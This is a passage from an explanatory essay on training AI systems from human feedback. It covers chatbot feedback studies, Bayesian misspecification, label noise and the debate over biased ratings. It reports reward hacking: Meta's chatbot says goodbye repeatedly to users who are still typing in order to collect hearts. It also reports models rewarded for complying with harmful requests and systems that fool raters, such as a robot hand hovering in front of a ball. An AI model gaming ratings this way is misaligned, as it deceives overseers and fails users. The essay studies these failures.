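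A second method didn't require the user to complain. The language model wrote 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scored them using the user's summary. The language model then learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

The researchers tested both methods on the conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model read a summary of each user's preferences and chose between the new answer and ChatGPT's original one.

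| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without the complaint | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites that used the complaint | 52.0% |
| The same, with the user's summary when answering | 54.9% |
| Trained with the personalised reward model | 51.3% |
| The same, with the user's summary when answering | 52.5% |

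In a small study, ten people preferred both trained models' answers to the original Llama's more than 70% of the time. Users' complaints therefore seem to have helped, but more than half of the improvement in the table also appeared when the model wrote its new answers without access to the complaints. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark, the rewrites had almost no advantage (35.2% against 34.7%). The personalised reward model reached 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the same model without any information about users.

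Noise was again a serious problem. Jin and colleagues dropped low-quality requests and any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. Training on rewrites improved results on the user test by 23.4 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 points without them. Feedback could also be matched to the wrong answer, because the researchers replaced the ChatGPT answers that users had responded to with answers from Llama. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT had been too brief could end up attached to a long answer from Llama.

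Liu and colleagues had less success. They used GPT-4o-mini to write improved answers with and without the user's complaint, then trained two smaller models on each set. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, including the complaints helped when the data came from WildChat. Vicuna-7B, for example, scored 6.86 out of 10 with them and 6.38 without. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, Vicuna scored 26.0 before training, 28.0 after training without the complaints, and 23.4 after training with them. Mistral-7B's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

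Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. For example, a model trained on many complaints that summaries are too short may add detail even when a user asks for one sentence.

They also found that praise can be misleading. In both collections they studied, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. A system that learns from both praise and complaints may therefore learn from each to comply with requests it should refuse.

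### Who decides whether an answer improved?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the complaints were useful, but that automatic judges did not detect this. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and prompted two models to improve the answers, with or without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 53% and 26% of the time, respectively.

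In cases where only the improvement made with the complaint had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the two versions without seeing the complaint. It preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the answer that still had the problem.

However, the figures for real conversations are weak evidence. A model counted as fixing the problem if its new answer did what the complaint asked, which is easier when the model can see the complaint. The automatic check for this also agreed poorly with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

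In a more controlled experiment, where the right answer was known, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good answers to technical questions. For example, they deleted a condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. Feedback explaining how to fix the error raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and Qwen's from 42.7% to 77.9%. Just saying that something was wrong also helped a little. The automatic check agreed well with people in this experiment, but the judge still chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the cases where Gemini had needed the feedback.

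The judge probably failed because it missed the same kinds of errors as the other model. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on questions where it had needed feedback to find the error than on questions where it hadn't. This is a problem for any pipeline that uses one model to filter feedback for another. The filter that helped Jin and colleagues may also have discarded some valid complaints about problems the reward model couldn't recognise.

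### Learning without labels

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both labels and a separate reward model. They show a language model the conversation up to its own answer, together with the user's next message, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answer had it known what the user would say. For each token (a word or part of a word) *y*ᵢ of the answer, the training signal is

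$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token, and π is the probability that the model gives to the token. Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model gives the extra words a lower probability when it takes the complaint into account, so training discourages them.

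The formula is closely related to the log-odds rule. If the model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule exactly, adding up the values for a whole answer *y* would give

$$\sum_i A_i = \log\frac{P(o \mid x, y)}{P(o \mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the user's message was after this answer than after a typical one. A complaint about length is more likely after a long answer, so it counts against long answers. A sudden question about arithmetic is about equally likely after any email draft, so the ratio is close to one and its logarithm close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues observed this pattern in their examples. Relevant replies produced strong positive or negative values, and unrelated ones changed almost nothing.

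They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. These came from a set that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, which contained about 3% of the original collection. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions | Maths and coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
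| Filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 |

The random conversations did little harm, which suggests that the method ignores many irrelevant messages. But they brought much smaller gains than the filtered conversations, so filtering still helped.

The method can also adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model quickly reversed its behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could exploit this to push a model towards unsafe answers, because the method can't distinguish harmful demands from reasonable ones.

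### Training on rare reactions in a live product

All the WildChat studies used old logs, but Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on reactions from its own users and then tested it on live traffic. Users can attach a heart to an answer, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up ratings.

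They trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. At the usual rate, collecting that many hearts would take about 100 million messages. The model learned to estimate the probability of a heart, so it didn't need to assume that every answer without one was bad. When reactions are this rare, the absence of a heart is very weak evidence about whether the user liked the answer. If users gave hearts to 0.5% of the answers they loved and 0.05% of the others, a heart would multiply the odds that they loved an answer by 10, while its absence would lower those odds by less than half a percent.

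The reward model predicted users' aggregate behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and mostly gave higher scores to a warm tone. Hearts were common in conversations about companionship and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

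For the live test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
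| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. A test with a few thousand users could easily have missed the difference, but with a million messages per version it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The chatbot learned to end conversations because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Users had probably given those hearts for the rest of the conversation, but the reward model attributed them to the farewell. Han and colleagues limited the problem by reducing the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, but they also gained only about a third as many extra hearts.

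## Errors that more data does not remove

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because users gave more hearts to messages containing "bye". A larger sample would only have confirmed that pattern, because a system that adds up signals counts each repetition of a systematic error as new evidence.

### How the robot becomes sure of something false

Suppose the owner doesn't mind having her open books shelved. The robot starts with even odds on whether she minds. It expects her to frown after 40% of shelvings if she does and 15% if she doesn't, so it allows for some frowns about other things, as the mixture likelihood described earlier does. But it always shelves books in the early evening, while she reads her work email, and some of the messages annoy her, so she frowns after 35% of shelvings.

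Each frown multiplies the odds that she minds by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7. Each shelving without a frown multiplies them by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. After 100 shelvings and 35 frowns, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.40}{0.15}\right)^{35}\left(\frac{0.60}{0.85}\right)^{65} \approx 120{,}000$$

to 1 that she minds, which is false. The robot passes 95% confidence after about 25 shelvings. If she had frowned at the expected rate of 15%, it would have become 95% sure of the right answer after about 20, so the false belief forms almost as quickly as the true one would have.

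If she frowns after a fraction *f* of shelvings, the log-odds change on average by

$$f\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.15} + (1-f)\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.85}$$

per shelving. This is zero when *f* is about 26%. The robot can therefore absorb up to 11 extra frowns per 100 shelvings and still reach the truth, though more slowly. Beyond that, its belief drifts the wrong way. After 100 shelvings at a frown rate of 35%, there is still about a 4% chance that she has happened to frown rarely enough for the right answer to be ahead. After 1,000 shelvings there is practically none.

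The robot would also have trouble noticing its mistake by checking its predictions. If she minded, it would expect about 40 frowns in 100 shelvings, give or take 5, so 35 would look normal. After 1,000 shelvings, 350 frowns instead of 400 would be clearly too few, but the robot might conclude that she minds a little less than it thought.

### The least wrong candidate

The robot went wrong because neither of its candidates included the email. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), the statistician Robert Berk was the first to study what happens to a Bayesian learner in this position as its data grow without limit. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the learner's belief ends up confined to the candidates that are least wrong, or to the true one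 alone if the model is correct.

"Least wrong" has an exact meaning here. If *p*(*s*) is how often a signal really occurs and *q*(*s*) is how often a candidate predicts it, the candidate's distance from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that belief concentrates near the candidates with the smallest divergence, even in models far more complicated than the robot's. If the true frown rate is 35%, the divergence is 0.005 for the candidate in which she minds and 0.122 for the candidate in which she doesn't. The log-odds grow by the difference, 0.117, per shelving.

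The divergence measures only how well a candidate predicts the signals. "She minds" predicts her face quite well, so the robot favors it, even though it is wrong about what she wants. The robot's confidence grows with how much better one candidate predicts than the other, even if the better one predicts poorly.

A learner can become very confident in one wrong answer even when another fits equally well. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner that allows only two values for a probability, 0.2 and 0.8, when the truth is neither. Suppose it watches a fair coin, which makes both values equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, which puts the odds at roughly 65,000 to 1 in favour of one of the values.

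This example also illustrates why belief need not settle down. Berk showed that the final set may contain several candidates and that the learner's division of belief among them may never settle. In an example from Peter Grünwald and John Langford, cited in the 2014 paper, a learner with infinitely many candidates never stops putting most of its belief on a bad one, though which one keeps changing. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives further examples in which belief fails to concentrate on the least wrong candidate unless additional conditions hold. A designer therefore can't count on the learner finding even the least wrong candidate.

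### Many signals with one cause

Errors can also share a cause without always favouring the same answer. For example, a bad month at work may make the owner frown at everything, and a good month may make her smile at everything. If each signal has an error with variance σ², and the errors in any two signals have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* signals has an error with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

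With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/*n*. This gives the earlier formula for how many independent signals *n* correlated ones are worth, now with every signal coming from the same person:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between signals, ρ, is 0.1, then 1,000 signals count for about as much as 10 independent ones. The first 100 count for about 9, and no number can count for more than 1/ρ, which is 10. A robot whose signals have a consistency of 0.55 needs about 150 independent signals to be 95% sure, so it can never become that sure with this much correlation.

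The ceiling applies only if every pair of signals is correlated. If frowns on the same evening share a cause but different evenings are independent, the effective number of signals keeps growing with the number of evenings. The robot should then judge how much evidence it has by the number of evenings it has observed, rather than the number of frowns.

Errors with a shared cause can look merely correlated to a manufacturer with data from many homes, but amount to bias for an individual owner. Suppose a company sells 1,000 of these robots. One shelves books while its owner reads email, and another while its owner watches a comedy. These circumstances distort the signals differently, so the company's average over all homes may be about right. But each robot gets signals only from its own home, where the same circumstance distorts all of them in the same direction.

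### Slower updating

Statisticians have proposed tempered updating for learners whose models may be wrong. The learner raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid s) \propto P(s \mid r)^{\eta}\,P(r)$$

At η = 1 this is the ordinary rule. At η = 0.1, each signal moves the log-odds a tenth as far. After 100 shelvings on email evenings, the robot is 76% sure that the owner minds, with odds of about 3 to 1 instead of 120,000 to 1. If she now tells it that she doesn't mind, and it assumes such remarks are right 90% of the time, its belief that she minds falls to about 26%. At odds of 120,000 to 1, the same remark would barely change its belief.

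But tempering doesn't change the direction of the drift. After 1,000 shelvings, the tempered robot also reaches odds of 120,000 to 1. To prevent this, a designer could lower η as signals accumulate, so that *n* of them never count for more than their effective number. With ρ = 0.1, the belief that she minds then levels off at about 76%. But this makes true beliefs level off too. If she frowned after only 15% of shelvings, the robot would never become more than about 82% sure that she doesn't mind.

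*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several methods for choosing η. It also explains why an untempered learner's stated confidence is unreliable. A learner with a wrong model may still estimate the right quantity, but its 95% probability range can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. Tempering can bring that figure closer to 95%, but it can't help when the estimate itself converges to the wrong value.

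### Varying the circumstances

To change the direction of the drift, the robot has to break the link between shelving and email. Suppose it shelves half of the books at breakfast, when the owner frowns at the expected rate of 15%. Her overall frown rate is then 25%, just below the tipping point. The belief now drifts towards the truth, but so slowly that the robot needs about 180 shelvings to become 95% sure.

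The robot can learn faster by comparing email evenings when it shelves her books with email evenings when it leaves them open. She frowns 35% of the time in both cases, so the frowns can't be about the shelving. If she did mind the shelving, she would frown about that as well as the email, and the rate would rise to about 54%. Once the robot knows that she normally frowns 35% of the time on email evenings, about 40 shelvings are enough to make it 95% sure that she doesn't mind.

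The robot can run a randomised experiment by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to shelve the books. Over time, annoying emails, low sun and bad moods will fall equally on both kinds of evening, so the comparison works even if the robot doesn't know about these causes. However, the coin can't separate things that always happen together. If the motor whines whenever the arm reaches for a shelf, the robot would have to reach without a book, or find a quieter way to shelve one, to learn whether the owner minds the noise or the shelving. The experiment also has a drawback if she does mind the shelving, because the robot will sometimes close a book she wanted left open.

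### Can networks learn from mostly wrong labels?

Some people who are optimistic about learning from human ratings think these worries are exaggerated, because neural networks can learn from very bad data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled examples to sets of correctly labelled images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network recognised more than 90% of new digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with 10 random labels for every correct one.

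The network could do this because the right label was still the most common. A random label for a picture of a 7 has a one in ten chance of being "7". Out of 101 labels, one correct and 100 random, about 11 are "7" and about 10 are each of the nine wrong digits. Because the wrong labels are spread evenly, their effects on training largely cancel out, and the extra "7" consistently moves the network toward the right answer.

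The amount of data needed fits the inverse-square rule. With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed 22,000 labels to reach 90% accuracy, 2,000 of them correct, and with 50 it needed 510,000, 10,000 of them correct. The right label's lead over each wrong one fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. By the inverse-square rule, that drop should require about 21 times as many labels, close to the 23 times the network needed.

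Rolnick and colleagues also tried biased noise. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, including those the network most easily confused with the right one. Accuracy was about the same as with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. If people's ratings are like this, a moderate bias should reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly.

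The result is less surprising for comparisons between two chatbot responses, because there are only two possible labels and the right one is the most common only if labelers choose it more than half the time. This is the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem. Networks can learn from mostly wrong labels only when the errors are spread across several wrong labels.

### Errors that people make predictably

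Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the best-known argument on the other side. It is number 20 in his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, quotes it in full. Yudkowsky says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings better must therefore also learn to predict these errors better, and the best predictor will give high scores to whatever fools the raters. He concludes that people will die if such a system perfectly maximises the ratings.

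The experiments with digits are consistent with the first part of this argument, because they excluded the kind of error it concerns. Rolnick and colleagues let the chance of a wrong label depend on the digit but not on the particular image, and they assumed that no one chose the errors to do harm. Some people write a 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a 7. If most labellers read these as sevens, the network will learn to do the same, however many digits it trains on and even if most labels for other digits are correct. The right label has to be the most common one for each kind of case, not just overall. The 572 wrong labels on justified refusals were a tiny share of WildReward's data, but they were enough to make it score helping with harmful requests above refusing them.

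Because people's errors are regular, a perfect predictor of ratings will be wrong wherever most raters are wrong. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs more than this, since the predictor might not be wrong about anything important, and a system might not pursue high ratings at all costs. Wentworth, who broadly defends the argument in the dialogue, says that it assumes a system that optimises hard for the ratings. On its own, the argument is compatible with training an AI on examples of happy and unhappy people, asking it for more of the happy kind, and getting what one wanted.

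Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic rather than a little worse. Wentworth replies that a small error would be fine if it were small everywhere, but people's ratings are far from what they want in many situations. In his example of a day at a theme park, queues took up 95% of his time but only about 30% of his memory, so a rating given afterwards would greatly overstate how good he had felt during the day.

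A short calculation supports Wentworth's condition. Let *R* be the true reward and *R̂* the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than *e*. If *a*\* is the best option and *â* is the one with the highest learned reward, then

$$R(a^*) \le \hat R(a^*) + e \le \hat R(\hat a) + e \le R(\hat a) + 2e$$

If a system's rating of every option is within *e* of the true value, picking the highest-rated option loses at most 2*e*, however many options there are. A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose a system correctly rates 999 of 1,000 options, whose values lie between 0 and 10, and overrates one worthless option by 100. The average error is 0.1, but the system picks the worthless option every time.

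The learned reward does not have to be accurate quite everywhere. Wentworth allows that errors can sometimes be larger among options that both the true and the learned reward rate very low, since the system has no reason to choose them. Tyre adds that some situations are too unlikely to matter. In the calculation, underrating a mediocre option also does no harm, but overrating a bad option does if it puts that option first.

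Tyre offers his own counterexample. At 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards light books that were quick to read. He sees page count as an ordinary imperfect measure rather than one that failed in some unfamiliar region. But the example fits Wentworth's condition well enough, because page count greatly overrates light books, and Tyre chose those books once he was trying to raise the count.

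He also suggests that enough examples of happy situations, perhaps a trillion, might fix a system's idea of happiness in every respect that matters. More varied examples could fill gaps in the data, leaving fewer situations in which the system has to guess. But they wouldn't correct a blind spot that all the raters share, because the examples would reflect it too. Wentworth, by contrast, expects an AI to form a reasonable idea of happiness anyway but to pursue high ratings instead, because training rewards high ratings wherever the two differ.

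The two sides can therefore agree about the statistics. They disagree about how often most people are wrong about the same kind of case, how much harm those errors do, and how strongly a system will select for them. Experiments in which a computer assigns wrong labels at random can't measure any of these things.

### How accurate the model of the person has to be

If a regular error is predictable, a designer could try to include it in the system's model of the person. No such model will be perfect, so it matters how much harm the remaining inaccuracy does. As the first section explained, Hong and colleagues proved that even a tiny inaccuracy can do great harm, but their proof relies on an artificially constructed kind of person.

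In that proof, every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take, so the harm doesn't come from an unlucky sample. But real biases, such as impatience, affect many actions in a similar way, including unobserved ones.

Their more encouraging result, which needs the smoothness condition, has an exact form. If θ\* is the true reward and θ̃ the inferred one, then on average over possible datasets

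$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where π\* describes how the person really chooses, π̃ is the model of how she chooses, and *D* is the same divergence that determines where a misspecified learner ends up. The constant *c* is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward.

The first test used simulated people on small maps. A person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer point worth less, and each step had a 30% chance of going astray. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance and set off for the goal when the nearer point was the better choice. A learner that assumed their mistakes were random would tend to overestimate how much they valued the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the learner's model of the person, without sudden jumps.

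Ten real people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their flights. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that models them as experts can infer that the pad is where they crashed. Hong and colleagues gradually changed the learner's model of the players from an expert pilot to one that imitated the ten people. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the model improved.

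These results support working on better models of people, but the test was easy. The learner had to find only a single number, and the researchers could build an accurate model of the players because they knew where the pad was. A home robot has no recordings of its owner's reactions labeled with what she really wanted.

A small error in the model also matters more when the robot chooses between two fixed candidates. In the book example, the robot eventually reaches the truth if the frown rate is 26%, but becomes certain of the opposite if the rate is 27%. If it were estimating how strongly she minds on a continuous scale, the same extra frowns would raise its estimate only slightly.

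### Mistaken evaluations

In the email example, the robot attributed her frowns to the wrong event. Mistaken evaluations, such as her frown over a page she wrongly thinks is lost, can be just as persistent. If she never looks closely enough to see the robot's bookmarks, the robot will learn from a hundred such frowns that she dislikes bookmarks.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. They mention a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp a ball. The trainers watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. A system that accounted for this mistake could infer that the trainers value grasping, instead of learning to hover in front of the ball.

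They describe each outcome by a list of features. If *b*ᵢ is how strongly the person believes feature *i* is present, and *w*ᵢ is how much she values it, her feedback on an outcome *o* is

$$F(o) = \sum_i b_i(o)\,w_i$$

The true value of the outcome comes from applying the same weights to its actual features. If the system knows her beliefs, it can solve for the weights and then apply them to the actual features.

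This isn't always possible. In one of their examples, a person rates programs that may have a security hole or a syntax error, and may be simple or valid. Only one program has a security hole, and she doesn't notice it. She therefore believes that none of them has one, so her ratings are compatible with any weight on security holes, even a positive one. A system trained on these ratings could reward insecure code.

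Adding one program with a hole that she does notice solves the problem. Suppose she gives 2 points to the valid program whose hole she missed, and −3 to an otherwise similar program whose hole she found. The difference shows that a hole is worth −5 to her, so the first program is really worth −3 too. A system that ignored her beliefs would treat these as contradictory ratings of programs with the same features, and would probably estimate a value somewhere in between. More programs with hidden holes would raise its estimate further.

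Lang and Forré's work is theoretical and initially assumes that the system knows exactly what the person believes. They show that a looser model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

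*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, takes a simpler approach by adjusting the noisy-choice model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match her real preferences, given what she knows and how well she can judge. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

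Both approaches give the system a reason to discount what people tell it. If the robot assumes that its owner has overlooked the bookmark, but she has seen it and dislikes bookmarks, it will dismiss her valid complaint every time she makes it. It is safer to show her the bookmark and see whether she still frowns.

### What raters believe about the system's abilities

People also judge behaviour by what they expect to happen next. Suppose a rater compares videos of a self-driving car on two roads, a short one along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so the rater's preference may depend on how well they expect the car to drive. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies how such expectations affect preferences and the systems that learn from them.

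They first simulated a rater and an agent on a small grid, with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the rater's judgments of its routes depended on how often she assumed this would happen. The table shows the average score after training.

| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent makes none | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
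| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the rater's assumption was correct. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the rater assumed it never did. An erratic agent whose rater trusted it completely learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off.

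Dandekar and colleagues then asked people to choose between pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. After removing inattentive participants, they compared 46 people in each group.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about, so it is less informative about hesitant judgements.

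Raters' mistakes about what a system can do can easily be systematic. If a company shows all its raters the same impressive demonstration, they will all tend to overrate the system, and hiring more raters won't help. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour. A company can do both without knowing in advance whether its raters overrate or underrate the system.

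### When people disagree

If 60% of labels favour response A and 40% favour response B, everyone may prefer A but choose wrongly 40% of the time, or 60% of people may consistently prefer A and the rest consistently prefer B. A reward model trained on the pooled labels gives A the same small advantage in both cases. This matches what everyone wants in the first case but is wrong for 40% of people in the second. More labels make the estimate of A's advantage more precise, but they do not correct this error.

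A developer can tell the cases apart by asking each person the same question twice. In the first case, people give the same answer both times only 52% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In the second, they always do. Real data will usually be a mixture. Suppose people repeat their answer 82% of the time, and everyone makes random errors at the same rate *e*. Then

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.82$$

which gives an error rate of 10%. If *q* is the share of people who really prefer A, the pooled labels satisfy

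$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.6$$

so *q* is 62.5%. Most of the disagreement in the labels is then disagreement between people, and a method that treats it all as noise would be correcting people who weren't mistaken. This calculation assumes that they don't simply remember and repeat their first answer.

Asking someone the same question twice separates random errors from consistent answers, but a consistent answer isn't always a real preference. Someone who misses the same security hole twice will give the same wrong rating twice. The developer can check for this by pointing out what the person may have missed before asking again. If she changes her answer, she was probably mistaken. If she understands the new information and still prefers the same option, the developer has good reason to believe that she wants it.

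The same ambiguity can arise in one home. Suppose the owner lives with a partner, the robot can't tell their faces apart, and each reacts to half of the shelvings. She minds having her books shelved and frowns after 55% of the shelvings she reacts to, while he likes a tidy room and frowns after 15% of his. Together they frown 35% of the time, and after 100 shelvings the robot again gives odds of 120,000 to 1 that "the owner" minds, though only she does. If it learned to tell them apart, it could leave her books open and shelve his.

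Even then, the robot wouldn't know what to do with a book the couple are both reading. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. The robot can use frowns to estimate how much each person minds, but the couple would have to decide how it should weigh one person's displeasure against the other's.

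## How acting on feedback changes the feedback

A robot that only watches its owner sees her reactions to whatever happens to occur. Once it chooses actions by the reactions it expects, it tends to pick actions it has overrated. An error that was rare and random in the data can then affect nearly everything the robot does.

### Why the highest score is often luck

Suppose the robot can arrange the living room in 100 ways, each worth exactly 5 out of 10 to the owner. It tries each one once and estimates a score from her face, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The 100 scores average about 5, but the robot adopts the arrangement with the highest score, which will be about 7.5 on average. The extra 2.5 points come entirely from random error, so her later reactions to the same arrangement will average 5.

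The table shows how much the robot overrates its favourite, on average, when all the options are equally good.

| Options | One rating each | 25 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Repeated measurement works because averaging 25 ratings cuts the random error to a fifth. When the robot has fewer ratings, it can allow for luck by moving its estimate only part of the way towards them, as the Kalman filter does with corrections. If the true values are normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an arrangement with a single score of 8 probably has a true value of about 5.6. One that averages 6 over 50 ratings probably has a true value of 5.9, so the robot should choose it despite its lower score.

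Unlucky low scores last longer than lucky high ones. The robot keeps using an arrangement it has overrated, so new reactions soon correct the mistake, but it may never try an underrated one again. The mall robot's method reduced this problem by sometimes returning to settings it had tried only a few times.

More ratings don't help if the owner's judgement is wrong in the same way each time. Suppose five of the 100 arrangements look tidier because the robot has put her unopened letters in a drawer. They are worth only 4, because she will miss a bill, but she rates what she can see and gives them 6 on average. With one rating per arrangement, one of these five gets the highest score about a third of the time. With 25 ratings each, one of them almost always does. The extra ratings remove the luck that sometimes put a harmless arrangement first, so the average true value of the robot's choice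 falls from about 4.7 to 4, which is worse than if it had chosen at random.

### Smiles without happiness

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalised them. Hibbard saw a danger in reducing those values to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

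Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a book chapter circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email about the draft, he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people are. He also pointed out that he had changed the proposal in 2004. In the newer version, the machine keeps relearning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as its reward, while separate learning processes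 work out how to bring happiness about.

Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is easier than knowing which of them should count. A superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human face. But its training examples included no molecular smileys, so they fit a rule that counts these as smiles just as well as a rule that doesn't. The number of possible rules is enormous. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> such images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that power. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises from its examples.

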